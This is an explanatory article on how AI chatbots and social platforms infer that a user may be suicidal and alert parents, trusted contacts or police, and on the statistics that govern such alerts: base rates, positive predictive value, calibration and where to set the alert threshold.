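# How AI systems should communicate uncertainty when they alert people about someone's inferred mental state

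## What these alerts are and who sends them

Several technology companies run software that reads what people type, infers that someone may be suicidal, in distress or dangerous, and sends a message about it to that person or to somebody else. *ChatGPT for Teens*, an assessment published in October 2026 by the American non-profit Common Sense Media, includes an email that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, sent on 28 August 2026 to tell a parent that a recent prompt from their 13-year-old "may be related to suicide or self-harm". Testers had invented the 13-year-old, registered the account and typed the prompts, but OpenAI sends real parents the same kind of email. It doesn't include what the child wrote, the time of day, or how likely it is that the prompt was related to suicide or self-harm.

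The *subject* is the person whose state of mind the software infers. An *alert* is the message that reaches a *recipient*, who can be a parent, a friend, a school, an employer, the police or the subject. The company's classifier (a program that sorts text into categories) scores conversations and marks the worrying ones with a *flag*, which nobody outside the company sees. Many flags never lead to an alert, because most current systems require a human reviewer to agree first.

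How well such a system works depends partly on the *base rate*, the share of a population that is in the mental state the system is meant to detect. For suicide risk among chatbot users, the usual starting point is OpenAI's figure from late 2025, repeated in NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), that 0.15% of ChatGPT's users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent in a given week. That is about 1.35 million people out of 900 million users. The figure is only a proxy for the base rate because it counts what people typed. It leaves out suicidal people who typed nothing about it and may include people who typed such things but were in no danger.

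Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500 people, are at risk. *Sensitivity* is the share of those 1,500 whom the system flags. At a sensitivity of 90%, it flags 1,350 of them and overlooks 150. Each person overlooked is a *miss*. *Specificity* is the share of everyone else whom the system leaves unflagged. At a specificity of 99%, it wrongly flags 1 in every 100 of them. A wrong flag that turns into an alert is a *false alarm*.

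### Trusted Contact

OpenAI launched Trusted Contact, its alert system for adults, on 7 May 2026. The user sets it up in ChatGPT's settings, ideally while nothing is wrong, by naming one other adult, such as a friend, relative or carer. OpenAI then sends that person an invitation that explains the role. They have a week to accept, and if they decline or don't respond in time, the user can choose someone else. The feature does nothing until somebody accepts. The contact doesn't need a ChatGPT account. OpenAI asks them to check in and listen, and makes clear that it doesn't expect them to act as a counsellor or crisis responder. The user or the contact can end the arrangement at any time.

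The second part begins when automated monitoring flags a conversation in which the user seems to be discussing suicide or self-harm in a way that suggests serious danger. According to *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI first warns the user in the chat that it may get in touch with their contact, encourages them to reach out themselves, and suggests a few opening lines. A small team of trained reviewers then looks at the situation, and OpenAI aims to have them finish in under an hour. If they conclude that there may be a serious safety concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text or app. In it, OpenAI gives the general reason, asks the contact to check in, and links to advice on handling the conversation, but includes no transcript or details of the chat.

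OpenAI promises in *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, its help page for the feature, that no conversation will go to human review under this scheme unless the user has seen the notice. Reviewers can therefore keep a false alarm from reaching the contact, but not from reaching the user. Someone whose dark joke the system misread will still learn that it classified them as suicidal, even if a reviewer soon dismisses the flag.

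OpenAI is fairly frank about the limits. It warns on the same help page that a notification "may not always reflect exactly what someone is experiencing", and it tells users not to treat the feature as an emergency service.

A larger limit is that people have to know Trusted Contact exists. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Rhitu Chatterjee reports that she, her editor and several other users had never seen a suggestion to set it up. A colleague who opened a new account didn't see one either, and when she asked ChatGPT about the feature by voice, it at first suggested that she was thinking of a different app. OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact did not yet work in voice mode, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone in distress who is typing. The company described adoption as good but gave no numbers.

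The specialists NPR consulted disagreed about who would use Trusted Contact. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose non-profit runs peer support groups for people with suicidal thoughts, had held focus groups in which members asked for something very similar, a person they could choose in advance while thinking clearly. Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, was less hopeful about people who have never told anyone about such thoughts. People seriously considering suicide tend to believe they are a burden on others, and a nudge from a chatbot may not change that belief. If both are right, Trusted Contact will mostly cover people who already have someone to tell.

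### Alerts to parents

The arrangement for teenagers is older; OpenAI announced it in *Introducing parental controls* on 29 September 2025. A parent can link their ChatGPT account to a teenager's and be alerted if something seems seriously wrong. Either can send the invitation, and the other must accept it. Alerts are then on by default, although OpenAI told Common Sense Media that none can arrive until the accounts have been linked for about three hours. When the software flags possible self-harm, trained reviewers examine the case, and if they see signs of acute distress, OpenAI contacts the parent by email, text message and push notification.

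OpenAI has since widened the list of triggers. On 13 July 2026 it began telling parents when it bans a linked teenager's account for violent activity, and said this was not meant to cover fiction, gaming, talk about news or politics, general anger or abstract questions. It added eating disorders on 18 August with *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which announced a version of the chatbot that switches on for anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 or whom OpenAI's software estimates to be under 18.

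The current rules are in OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT*. Reviewers check every concern about self-harm or disordered eating before OpenAI alerts a parent, though the process for banned accounts may differ. The parent gets a brief description of the type of concern and, where available, some sources of help. They do not get the conversation, and OpenAI's support staff cannot share it on request. A teenager can unlink the accounts at any time, but OpenAI then tells the parent, and the alerts stop. The help page doesn't mention teenagers getting a notice like the one adults see before a reviewer looks at their case, so a teenager may first learn of the inference from a parent.

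Meta started with a simpler signal, a teenager's searches. *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), posted in February, announced that Instagram would notify parents if their teenager repeatedly searched for suicide or self-harm terms within a short time. The alerts go only to parents who use Instagram's supervision tools. They began in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada, and were available worldwide by 13 August 2026. The searches that count include phrases that promote suicide or suggest the teenager wants to hurt themselves, as well as the words "suicide" and "self-harm" on their own. Instagram already blocks such searches and shows helplines instead of results. Parents receive an email, text or WhatsApp message as well as an in-app notification, which opens a full-screen explanation and an offer of expert advice.

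In these alerts, Meta reports that the teenager searched for these terms several times and leaves the parent to infer the state of mind. In July 2026, Meta added alerts for conversations with its own chatbot, Meta AI, and for these the company makes the inference itself. According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, it consulted parents and experts on which conversations deserve an alert, and then built a dedicated AI system to find them. The system looks for a clear reference to hurting oneself, "even if that reference is subtle", which is hard for a classifier or a person to detect. Staff review every flagged chat by hand while Meta improves its detection. If the teenager's intent is still ambiguous after that, Meta alerts the parent. The chatbot alerts started in the same four countries, and Meta planned to offer them to supervising parents everywhere by the end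 of 2026.

Google may also start sending these alerts to parents. *Gemini prepares to let parents know when kids discuss self-harm* (Schenck and AssembleDebug, 2026) reported in November that an unreleased part of Google's Android app contained text that would tell children that a parent will hear about any chats "related to hurting yourself" with Gemini, Google's chatbot. Features found this way are not always released.

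Police and emergency services also receive alerts, as parents and friends do. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI referred over 200 cases to the police or other law enforcement agencies (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Meta counted more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services in a year over posts on Facebook and Instagram.

### Needless alarm and false reassurance

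An alert about someone who is fine causes needless alarm. It frightens a parent, and it may lead a teenager to stop confiding in any system that reports to their parents. The opposite failure is false reassurance, or unwarranted confidence that someone is well. A recipient can get it from an alert so mild that it sounds routine, or from receiving no alert.

A parent who has linked accounts to an alert system may find a week without alerts reassuring, whereas a parent without such a system has no reason to read anything into the silence. Meta quoted Vicki Shotbolt, who heads the British organisation Parent Zone, welcoming the Instagram alerts because they should give parents "greater peace of mind" that they will know if their teenager is looking for this material on Instagram. But the alerts cover searches on only one app, and their absence is only as reassuring as the system is sensitive.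 In August 2026, Torney and Radesky raised the same worry about OpenAI's alerts in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*. Outsiders did not know how long the messages took to arrive or how often the system failed to send one it should have sent. When Common Sense Media tested new accounts with explicit disclosures that autumn, no alerts came.

A company can easily send fewer false alerts or miss fewer people at risk, but doing both is much harder because people at risk and people who are fine often type the same things. For example, if Instagram's rule triggered an alert after a single search, Meta would reach the parent of a teenager who searched once and meant it, but also the parents of every teenager who typed the same word after a news story, a song or a biology lesson. If the rule required ten searches, Meta would avoid most of those false alerts but would also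 fail to alert some families that needed to know. The same tradeoff applies to a classifier's score. Wherever the company sets the threshold for acting, it will misjudge some people, and moving the threshold changes which people it misjudges.

Better evidence can reduce both false alarms and missed cases, for example if the software reads a whole conversation instead of one sentence. Human review reduces only false alarms, because reviewers see only the conversations that the software flagged. They cannot help someone the software missed, and they will sometimes dismiss a correct flag.

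OpenAI conceded in 2025 that it might raise an alarm when there was no real danger, but judged that better than staying silent. Meta also chose to err on the side of caution, but added that too many unnecessary notifications would make all of them less useful. If parents start to ignore alerts because they get so many, they will miss some real dangers.

### Why a state of mind is hard to warn about

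Someone told that their daughter may be suicidal can't check the way they could look for a fire after hearing a smoke alarm. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American whose story NPR told in August 2026, died by suicide in February 2025. Her parents knew that she was anxious and sleeping badly, and at first put it down to job hunting. By late November she was worse and had used the word depression. But neither they nor her best friend knew how bad things were, and her therapist did not know that she was suicidal. She had told ChatGPT that she was, in chats that ran to nearly 1,800 pages. Cases like hers are the best argument for alerts, since the chat log may be the only place where the evidence exists. They also show how hard it is for recipients to check an alert, since even close family and friends may not know how bad things are.

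A person can also be in despair at midnight and calm by breakfast, or the reverse, and an alert describes only how they seemed when they typed. Even an hour's review, plus the time the message sits unread, may make it out of date. OpenAI cautions the contact in its sample notice that its systems may not reflect what the person is feeling "at this moment".

The subject of an alert can dispute it. A teenager may say that the messages were for a story, which may be true, but a teenager hiding the truth could say the same. The denial alone is therefore weak evidence, and a parent who refuses to believe it may do damage if the child was being honest. The subject can also avoid setting off an alert by telling the chatbot less. Schenck and AssembleDebug wondered whether Google's planned banner would have this effect, leading children who know a parent will be alerted to hide their troubles from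 the chatbot as well. The alerts would then stop, and the parent would not be able to tell why.

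## From a classifier's score to the chance that someone is at risk

A parent who receives an alert wants to know whether their child is in danger, but the company has only a flag on something the child typed.

Suppose a 15-year-old types "I don't want to be here any more". Someone could make three different claims about her. The mildest is that she wrote something that reads like a suicidal thought, which two people could quickly check by reading the chat. A stronger claim is that she is suicidal tonight. A clinician could test that by talking to her, but might still get it wrong. The strongest is that she will attempt suicide in the next three months, which nobody can check until the three months are over. A company might be 95% sure about what she wrote, put the chance that she is suicidal at 12%, and have almost no idea whether she will attempt suicide. If it then tells her father that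 it found "signs of suicide risk", he can't know which claim it means and will probably assume the worst.

Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, runs a classifier that flags conversations that may contain suicidal thoughts, and it also flags fiction centred on suicide or self-harm. When a novelist drafts a scene about a character's suicide, the flag is correct about the text but is very weak evidence about the novelist's state of mind. This does little harm at Anthropic, where the flag brings up a banner with helplines that the novelist can ignore, but it would cause a false alarm if the company alerted the novelist's sister instead.

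### OpenAI's estimates

The 0.15% figure comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of weekly users showed possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania. About 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent, and 0.01% contained possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some users fall into more than one group, so adding the percentages would count them more than once.

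These are all claims about text, but reporters soon turned them into claims about people. OpenAI had described "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent" in conversations. ABC7 Bay Area reported in *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) that the conversations indicated that 1.2 million people a week "are considering taking their own lives". Dawn also left out the word "potential" in its headline, *Over a million people every week show ‘suicidal intent’ on ChatGPT*. Someone writing an alert in a hurry could easily make the same mistake about one teenager.

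OpenAI cautioned that such rare conversations are hard to measure and that its estimates might change materially. In a footnote, it described a tradeoff between *precision*, the fraction of flagged conversations that are unsafe, and *recall* (also called sensitivity), the fraction of unsafe conversations that the system flags. OpenAI wrote that to get enough recall, "we have to tolerate some false positives". It compared this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. It didn't give the precision or recall of its own system.

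The 0.15% does put some limits on them. If OpenAI simply counted the users its system flagged, at most 0.15% of all users were wrongly flagged, and the specificity was at least about 99.85%. If it corrected the count for errors, or had people check a sample, the classifier could be much less specific. OpenAI doesn't explain which it did. The 99% in the invented example is therefore an illustration and may be too low or too high for a real system.

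OpenAI appears not to have published newer estimates, although its *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) says that weekly users grew from 800 million in October 2025 to more than 900 million by February 2026. OpenAI's first report on teenagers came out in October 2026. The figures in Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) cover how long teenagers spend in the chatbot and whether they take breaks. A base rate for teenagers would be more useful for judging alerts to parents, since teenagers may differ from adults in how often they are suicidal and how often they joke about it.

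### Why most flags are wrong

The hypothetical system correctly flags 1,350 of its 1,500 users at risk. It also wrongly flags 1% of the other 998,500, or 9,985 people. Of the 11,335 people flagged, 11.9%, or about 1 in 8, are at risk. Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value*.

The general formula follows from Bayes' rule. There are two ways to work out the share of all users who are both at risk and flagged. One is to take the share at risk and multiply it by the share of those whom the system flags, which is base rate × sensitivity. The other is to take the share flagged and multiply it by the share of those who are at risk, which is the positive predictive value. Both must give the same answer, so

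positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / (share of all users flagged).

The flagged users are either at risk or not, so the bottom of the fraction has two parts:

positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) / [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)].

With the example's numbers, that is 0.00135 / (0.00135 + 0.009985), or 0.119.

People often confuse sensitivity, the share of people at risk whom a classifier flags, with positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who are at risk. Parents who receive an alert need the second figure, but a product manager who hears that the classifier flags 90% of users at risk and only 1% of the others might well promise them that an alert is at least 90% reliable. Overall accuracy is no better a guide, since the example system classifies 99.0% of users correctly, while a program that never flagged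 anybody would be right about 99.85% of them.

The same calculation is easier to do in your head with odds. The *likelihood ratio* of a flag is its probability if the person is at risk divided by its probability if they are not, here 90% divided by 1%, or 90. Before the flag, the odds that a user is at risk are 1,500 to 998,500, or about 1 to 666. The flag multiplies those odds by 90, to about 1 to 7.4, which is again a probability of 11.9%. The flag is very strong evidence, since it makes risk about 80 times as likely as before, but the person is still probably not at risk.

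How much the answer moves depends on which number changes:

| Change to the example | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Sensitivity rises from 90% to 100% | 1,500 | 9,985 | 13% |
| Specificity rises from 99% to 99.9% | 1,350 | 999 | 57% |
| Base rate rises from 0.15% to 1.5% | 13,500 | 9,850 | 58% |
| Base rate falls to 0.07%, as for psychosis or mania | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |

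Finding every person at risk would barely raise the share of flags that are right, because the number of wrong flags would stay the same. Cutting the wrong flags to a tenth would raise it greatly, and so would starting with a group in which risk is ten times as common. Human review before an alert also removes some wrong flags, so the share of alerts that are right can be well above 12%.

The example covers only one round of screening. If the classifier screened the same million people every week and its mistakes were random, about 41% of those who were fine would be wrongly flagged at least once within a year. Real mistakes would be less evenly spread, because the classifier would repeatedly flag the same people, such as crime novelists and teenagers with a dark sense of humour.

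A company can also gather more evidence about each person. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that carry signs of danger into later conversations, because a request that looks ordinary on its own may mean something else after earlier distress. Suppose that, after a flag, the system finds a second sign that is five times as common among people at risk as among others. The odds that the person is at risk rise from 1:7.4 to about 1:1.5, or a 40% chance. Multiplying the odds by five is valid only if the second sign is just as informative once the first has appeared, and often it isn't. For example, a novelist whose character says one suicidal thing will have her say another, so the second message adds little evidence about the novelist.

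OpenAI tested the summaries along with related changes and found that ChatGPT performed 50% better in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. The test measured how safely ChatGPT replied, so it doesn't show how much more often the company was right about the user. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, which suggests that some errors carry over.

### How well anyone can predict suicide

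Researchers have been trying to predict suicide for about 50 years, and they can check their predictions against hospital and death records. *Prediction Models for Suicide Attempts and Deaths* (Belsher et al., 2019) reviewed 17 studies of 64 prediction models, covering more than 14 million people in five countries. Most of the models had good overall accuracy (0.80 or higher). But for death by suicide, most had a positive predictive value of 0.01 or less, which means that at most one in every 100 people they marked as high risk went on to die by suicide.

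A model can identify patients at higher risk of suicide far better than chance, even though few of the patients it flags go on to attempt it. *Predicting Suicide Attempts and Suicide Deaths Following Outpatient Visits* (Simon and colleagues, 2018) describes models that scored patients from their health records and depression questionnaires. Among visits to mental health specialists, the 5% with the highest scores accounted for 43% of the suicide attempts and 48% of the suicides that followed. Yet only 5.4% of those high-scoring patients attempted suicide within 90 days, and 0.26% died by suicide. A message that someone is "at high risk of suicide" could refer to either figure, although the first is about twenty times the second.

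Simon and colleagues' results also show how generous the invented example is. When they marked only the top 1%, specificity was 99.1%, close to the example's, but sensitivity was 16.8% rather than 90%. Of the patients they marked, 10.4% attempted suicide. To catch 92% of attempts, they had to mark half of all visits, and the positive predictive value fell to 1.1%. They were predicting an act up to three months away, which is harder than recognising a present state. A classifier of present distress could do better, but nobody should assume it has both 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity without evidence.

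Machine learning algorithms predict suicide about as well as the questionnaires clinicians used before. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or hospital-treated self-harm. In studies that followed a whole group of patients, the algorithms identified about 45% of the people who later died by suicide and 46% of those who harmed themselves. The positive predictive values were 6% for suicide and 17% for self-harm. For the questionnaires, *Predicting suicidal behaviours using clinical instruments* (Carter, Milner and colleagues) found a pooled positive predictive value of 5.5% for suicide.

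Some of the more impressive results in this field come from how researchers chose their samples. Case-control studies compare people known to have harmed themselves with people who have not. Spittal and colleagues found a pooled sensitivity of 82% for self-harm in these studies, against 46% in other studies. The two groups are often the same size, and when half the people in a sample have harmed themselves, almost any flag looks reliable.

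More elaborate models have brought only small gains. In *Complex modeling with detailed temporal predictors*, the best combination of models had a positive predictive value of 11.1% for suicide attempts among the top 1% of scores, compared with 10.4% for the original, simpler model. *Predicting suicide death among veterans after psychiatric hospitalization using transformer based models* (2025) used the type of neural network behind today's chatbots. The 5% of patients with the highest predicted risk accounted for 45% of the suicides in the 180 days after discharge, and about 1.6% of that group died by suicide.

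The base rate does change the answer. Spittal and colleagues calculated what a result with a likelihood ratio of 10, slightly better than the pooled algorithms managed, would mean in different groups. In the general population, where about 1 person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, it would raise the chance of suicide to 0.1%. Among people who have just left hospital after self-harm, it would raise the chance of suicide within a year to 17%, and of further self-harm to 66%. *Prediction of Suicide Attempts* shows the same effect in real patients. Its models identified two-thirds of those who attempted suicide within a month, at a positive predictive value of about 30%. That was only a little over twice the rate in the whole sample, which implies a likelihood ratio of around 3, compared with 90 in the invented example. The positive predictive value was still higher than the example's 12%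 because the patients were at much higher risk to begin with.

Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, examined 167 models and argued that pessimism about them isn't based on evidence. They relied mainly on the C index, which is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen person who went on to harm themselves above a randomly chosen person who did not. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model would score 1. When researchers tested models on new data, the median was 0.81, which is comparable to models that doctors use for heart disease. *Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* (2024) adds that positive predictive value is always low for rare outcomes, and that a low value can still justify acting. In one economic analysis, a safety plan and follow-up phone calls were worth their cost in American primary care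 if at least 0.8% of the patients chosen would otherwise have attempted suicide.

The two camps disagree more about how to use the numbers than about the numbers themselves. Spittal and colleagues think the models are too inaccurate to decide who gets treatment, and would rather offer every patient who has self-harmed a proper assessment. A good C index helps a health service decide which of 1,000 patients to phone first, but it is not much use to a father who has received a single message about his daughter. He needs the positive predictive value, which is likely to be very low for a claim about what she will do.

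These results come mostly from health records and insurance claims, so they apply only roughly to chatbots. A chat may contain a plain statement of intent, which a billing code never does. But a hospital has records of earlier attempts and diagnoses, which a chatbot company usually lacks.

### How well language models recognise risk

The closest evidence for a claim about someone's present risk comes from a group of tests, published in 2025 and 2026, of how language models handle someone who may be suicidal. *K-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model identifies the risk a person has expressed, gathers relevant information and responds in proportion. It doesn't measure whether the person later attempts suicide. The leading models did well enough that *K-Bench* supports using them, carefully, to recognise concerns that a human should then review. Giving models more time to reason did not improve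 how they handled risk on average, so a company can't count on longer reasoning to fix bad flags.

For *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians wrote profiles of ten imaginary users, giving each a level of suicide risk (none, low, high or immediate) and a degree of openness about it. Language models then played these users in 90 conversations with three general-purpose chatbots, and six clinicians and a language model rated the conversations. This design is useful because the researchers know each user's true risk level, which nobody knows in a real chat.

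The drawback of such a set is that it has a far higher share of at-risk people than real traffic. If only one profile in ten were at risk, about 91% of the people the invented classifier flagged would be at risk. At a base rate of 0.15%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, that figure falls to about 12%. A company that tunes and tests its system on a set like this could sincerely believe that nearly all its alerts will be correct.

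Companies' own tests have the same problem, and most of them measure how the chatbot replied, not whether it judged the user's state correctly. Anthropic's late-2025 models responded appropriately to at least 98.6% of single messages that involved clear risk. In longer conversations, where the user's meaning is often unclear, its best model responded appropriately 86% of the time. OpenAI's model met the company's standard in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide. OpenAI had picked these conversations because they were likely to go wrong, and had warned that the error rates did not represent ordinary use. ABC7 Bay Area still reported the result as an admission that ChatGPT fails to direct people to help 9% of the time.

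None of these figures can be used in the formula for positive predictive value. The formula requires the sensitivity and specificity of the classifier that triggers alerts, measured on ordinary users, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports them in these accounts.

### Calibration and the Brier score

So far a flag has been a yes or a no, but it usually comes from a score between 0 and 1. A score of 0.8 can safely be read as an 80% chance only if the classifier has good *calibration*, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the thing turns out to be true. Of all the people it puts at 80%, about 80% should be at risk.

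Suppose a classifier gives each of 100 people an 80% chance of being at risk, and 40 of them are. One way to measure the error is the *Brier score*, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for someone at risk and 0 for someone who is not. Lower is better. The squared difference is (0.8 − 1)², or 0.04, for each of the 40 people at risk and (0.8 − 0)², or 0.64, for each of the other 60, so the score is 0.40. If the classifier had given everyone a 40% chance, the score would have been 0.24.

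The difference between the two scores, 0.16, is the penalty for poor calibration, and equals the square of the gap between 80% and 40%. The remaining 0.24 arises because the classifier gave all 100 people the same number, which did not separate the 40 from the 60. A perfect classifier would have given the 40 a probability of 100% and the rest 0%, and scored 0.

Brier scores look deceptively good for rare conditions. In the million-user example, someone who ignored the chats and gave every user a 0.15% chance of being at risk would score 0.0015. If the classifier gives flagged people a 12% chance and everyone else zero, it scores 0.0013, a modest improvement. If it gives flagged people a 90% chance, it scores 0.0083, more than five times as bad as ignoring the chats. All three scores are close to zero, so a company could present any of them as good. The last two cases have identical flags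 and differ only in the stated probability, so an alert that overstates the probability can be worse than no information.

Developers of suicide models have mostly neglected calibration. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that researchers had checked it for only 15 of the 167 models during development, and in 9 of 29 later tests on new data. Some models did well, including one that predicts suicide among people with severe mental illness, which had good calibration overall in two separate tests. But Simon's models for suicide deaths overestimated the risk by two to four times among the highest 0.5% of scores. An alert system acts on the highest scores, so an error there matters more than one among the millions of people who score too low to trigger an alert.

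### What breaks calibration

A frequent cause is the mix of examples in the training data. Because real cases are rare, developers often train a classifier on a sample in which they are common, sometimes half the sample. In a sample that is half real cases, 98.9% of the invented system's flags would be correct, and a classifier trained on it might well give a flagged user a score of 98.9%. Among real users, 12% of the flags would still be correct. Seyedsalehi and colleagues found that developers had rebalanced the data for 41 models and had corrected the resulting probabilities for one.

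The labels can also be wrong. A classifier learns from conversations that people have marked as showing risk or not, so at best its probabilities match those people's opinions. When OpenAI had clinicians judge whether ChatGPT's replies in sensitive conversations were desirable, the clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. They were judging the replies rather than the users' risk, but there is little reason to think that judging a stranger's state of mind from a transcript is easier. When a condition is rare, even a small bias in the labels can cause large errors. If clinicians wrongly marked just 1 in 200 of the people who were fine, they would add nearly 5,000 false cases to the example's 1,500 real ones. A classifier perfectly calibrated to those labels would greatly overstate the risk, and tests against the same labels would not reveal the error.

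Calibration can also fail when the population changes. If a company builds a classifier on data from adults and then uses it on teenagers, or if a news story prompts millions of people to talk about suicide, the scores no longer correspond to the same frequencies. In the example, halving the base rate alone cuts the positive predictive value from 12% to about 6%. One of Simon's medical models, for suicide attempts after general medical visits, also underestimated the risk when researchers tried it at a new centre.

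A classifier can be well calibrated on average and still be wrong for every group it scores. Suppose it gives 2,000 people a 12% chance of being at risk, and half of them belong to one group and half to another. If 18% of the first group and 6% of the second are at risk, the overall rate is exactly 12%, but the classifier understates the risk for the first group and doubles it for the second. Differences in how groups use language make such errors likely. Many young people write "I'm dead" when something is funny, and a classifier trained on older or more formal writers may take it literally. It may also miss someone who describes despair in a dialect or idiom that was rare in its training data. Existing research gives little indication of how large these errors are. Of the models and later tests that Seyedsalehi and colleagues reviewed, 6% came from outside North America, Europe and Australia,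 and *K-Bench* lists culture among the topics that need further study.

A company could skip the classifier and ask a language model how likely it is that the user is suicidal. The model will write "85%" if asked, but it produces that number the way it produces any other text. Unless someone has checked thousands of such answers against whether the users were actually suicidal, nobody knows how often the model is right when it writes "85%". Language models have often been overconfident about their own answers, and a fluent explanation can make the number more convincing without making it more accurate.

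### Recalibration

The remedy is to correct the classifier's probabilities afterwards, without changing the classifier. If the only problem is that the training sample had too many cases, arithmetic can correct them. Suppose a flag meant a 98.9% chance that someone was at risk in a sample where half the people were. Those are odds of 90 to 1. Multiplying them by the true starting odds of 1 to 666 gives odds of 90 to 666, or a 12% chance. This assumes that sensitivity and specificity are the same among real users as they were in training.

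In other cases the company has to learn the correction from data. It collects a large number of past scores, finds what share of the people at each score level were at risk, and replaces the score with that share. A common method, *isotonic regression*, fits a series of steps that never go down, so a higher score never becomes a lower probability. Seyedsalehi and colleagues describe a model for predicting suicide attempts whose calibration was extremely poor in two tests on new patients. In the second test, calibration improved after researchers applied isotonic regression.

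It is hard to find out who was actually at risk. A hospital can look up later attempts and deaths, but a chatbot company that flagged someone as seeming suicidal would need a clinician to interview them soon afterwards, with their consent. To confirm that the 12% in the example is right to within two percentage points, the company would need about 1,000 such interviews with flagged users, and another 1,000 for each dialect or age group it wanted to check separately. The users who agreed to talk might not be typical. Data are scarcest for the highest predicted risks. In one of the tests of the model for severe mental illness, only 1.3% of patients had a predicted risk above 5%, which left few cases for checking the highest predictions. The correction also goes out of date whenever the users or the classifier change.

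Recalibration cannot sort people any better than the original score did. In the earlier example, it would lower the score from 80% to 40% for all 100 people, but the company still wouldn't know which 60 of them were fine.

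## Deciding when to send an alert

Suppose a company has recalibrated its classifier and trusts its estimate that a flagged user has a 12% chance of being at risk. The company still has to decide whether to tell anyone. If it sends an alert about every such user, it will be wrong in 88 of 100 cases. If it stays silent, it will leave the other 12 without help that an alert might have brought. The right choice depends on how bad each mistake is.

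### The threshold formula

Call the probability that someone is at risk p. If they are at risk, an alert does an amount of good B, compared with staying silent. If they are fine, it does an amount of harm H. On average, then, an alert does p × B of good and (1 − p) × H of harm, and the company should send it when the good is greater:

p × B > (1 − p) × H.

Solving for p gives

p > H / (H + B).

The right-hand side is the *threshold*, the probability above which the company should send an alert. If a correct alert does 20 times as much good as a false alarm does harm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 5%, and the company should send an alert about the user whose chance is 12%. If the good and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50%, and the company should not send one.

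Only the ratio of H to B matters, so you don't have to measure either on an absolute scale. You can set the threshold by asking how many false alarms you would accept for each correct alert. Someone who says 20 has a threshold of about 5%, and someone who says one has a threshold of 50%. If the example company sent alerts about all 11,335 people it flagged, it would cause 7.4 false alarms for each correct alert, which the first person would accept and the second would not.

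The 12% is an average, so the company should compare the threshold with each person's probability wherever it can. Suppose half of the flagged users have a 22% chance of being at risk and the other half have a 2% chance. The average is 12%, which is above a threshold of 5%, but alerts about the second half would do more harm than good. Poor calibration causes a similar error. If the threshold is 50% and a classifier gives people a score of 80% when their true chance is 40%, the company will send alerts about them that it shouldn't.

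B is also easy to overestimate, because it has to average over everything the recipient might do. An alert about someone at risk does no good if the recipient ignores it, and it may do harm if the recipient panics. If a correct alert helps only a tenth as often as the company assumed, B falls from 20 times H to twice H, and the threshold rises from about 5% to 33%. H can be larger than it looks, too, because a parent who has had one false alarm may trust the next alert less.

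### Friends and police officers

If a company alerts a friend by mistake, the result is usually an awkward phone call, whereas a mistaken police visit can frighten or injure someone who was fine. But officers can do more good when the danger is real, because they can reach a person in minutes and break down a door.

For example, a needless message to a friend might do 1 unit of harm, and a warranted one 20 units of good. A police visit might do 100 units of harm if it is needless and 100 units of good if it is warranted. The threshold would then be about 5% for the message and 50% for the police visit, even though a warranted visit does five times as much good as a warranted message.

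The company can often choose between messaging the friend and sending the police, which raises the threshold for sending the police a little further. Compared with messaging the friend, sending the police adds 80 units of good if the person is at risk and 99 units of harm if they aren't. The threshold for sending the police is therefore a 99/(99 + 80), or about 55%, probability that the person is at risk.

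These numbers are invented, and better software would not supply real ones. More data can help a classifier estimate p more accurately, but it can't determine how many families it is acceptable to frighten in order to reach one teenager in time. People disagree about that because they give different weight to privacy, safety and a teenager's trust in their parents. Larry Magid, who runs the online safety organisation ConnectSafely and advised Meta to adopt its alerts, believes both that teenagers have a right to privacy and that parents need to know if their child may be at risk. Someone who holds both beliefs could set the threshold at 5% or at 50%.

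The company that picks the threshold also bears few of the consequences of its errors, since false alarms burden the family and missed cases harm the person at risk. The company mostly faces bad publicity and lawsuits, which follow deaths far more often than they follow needless phone calls. An adult who nominates a trusted contact could choose the threshold themselves if the company asked how many false alarms they would accept.

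### What human review adds

A second check can raise the probability before anyone outside the company hears anything. Suppose human reviewers in the example pass 90% of the correct flags and 10% of the wrong ones:

| | At risk | Fine | Share at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the classifier | 1,350 | 9,985 | 12% |
| Dismissed by reviewers | 135 | 8,986 | 1.5% |
| Alerts sent | 1,215 | 999 | 55% |

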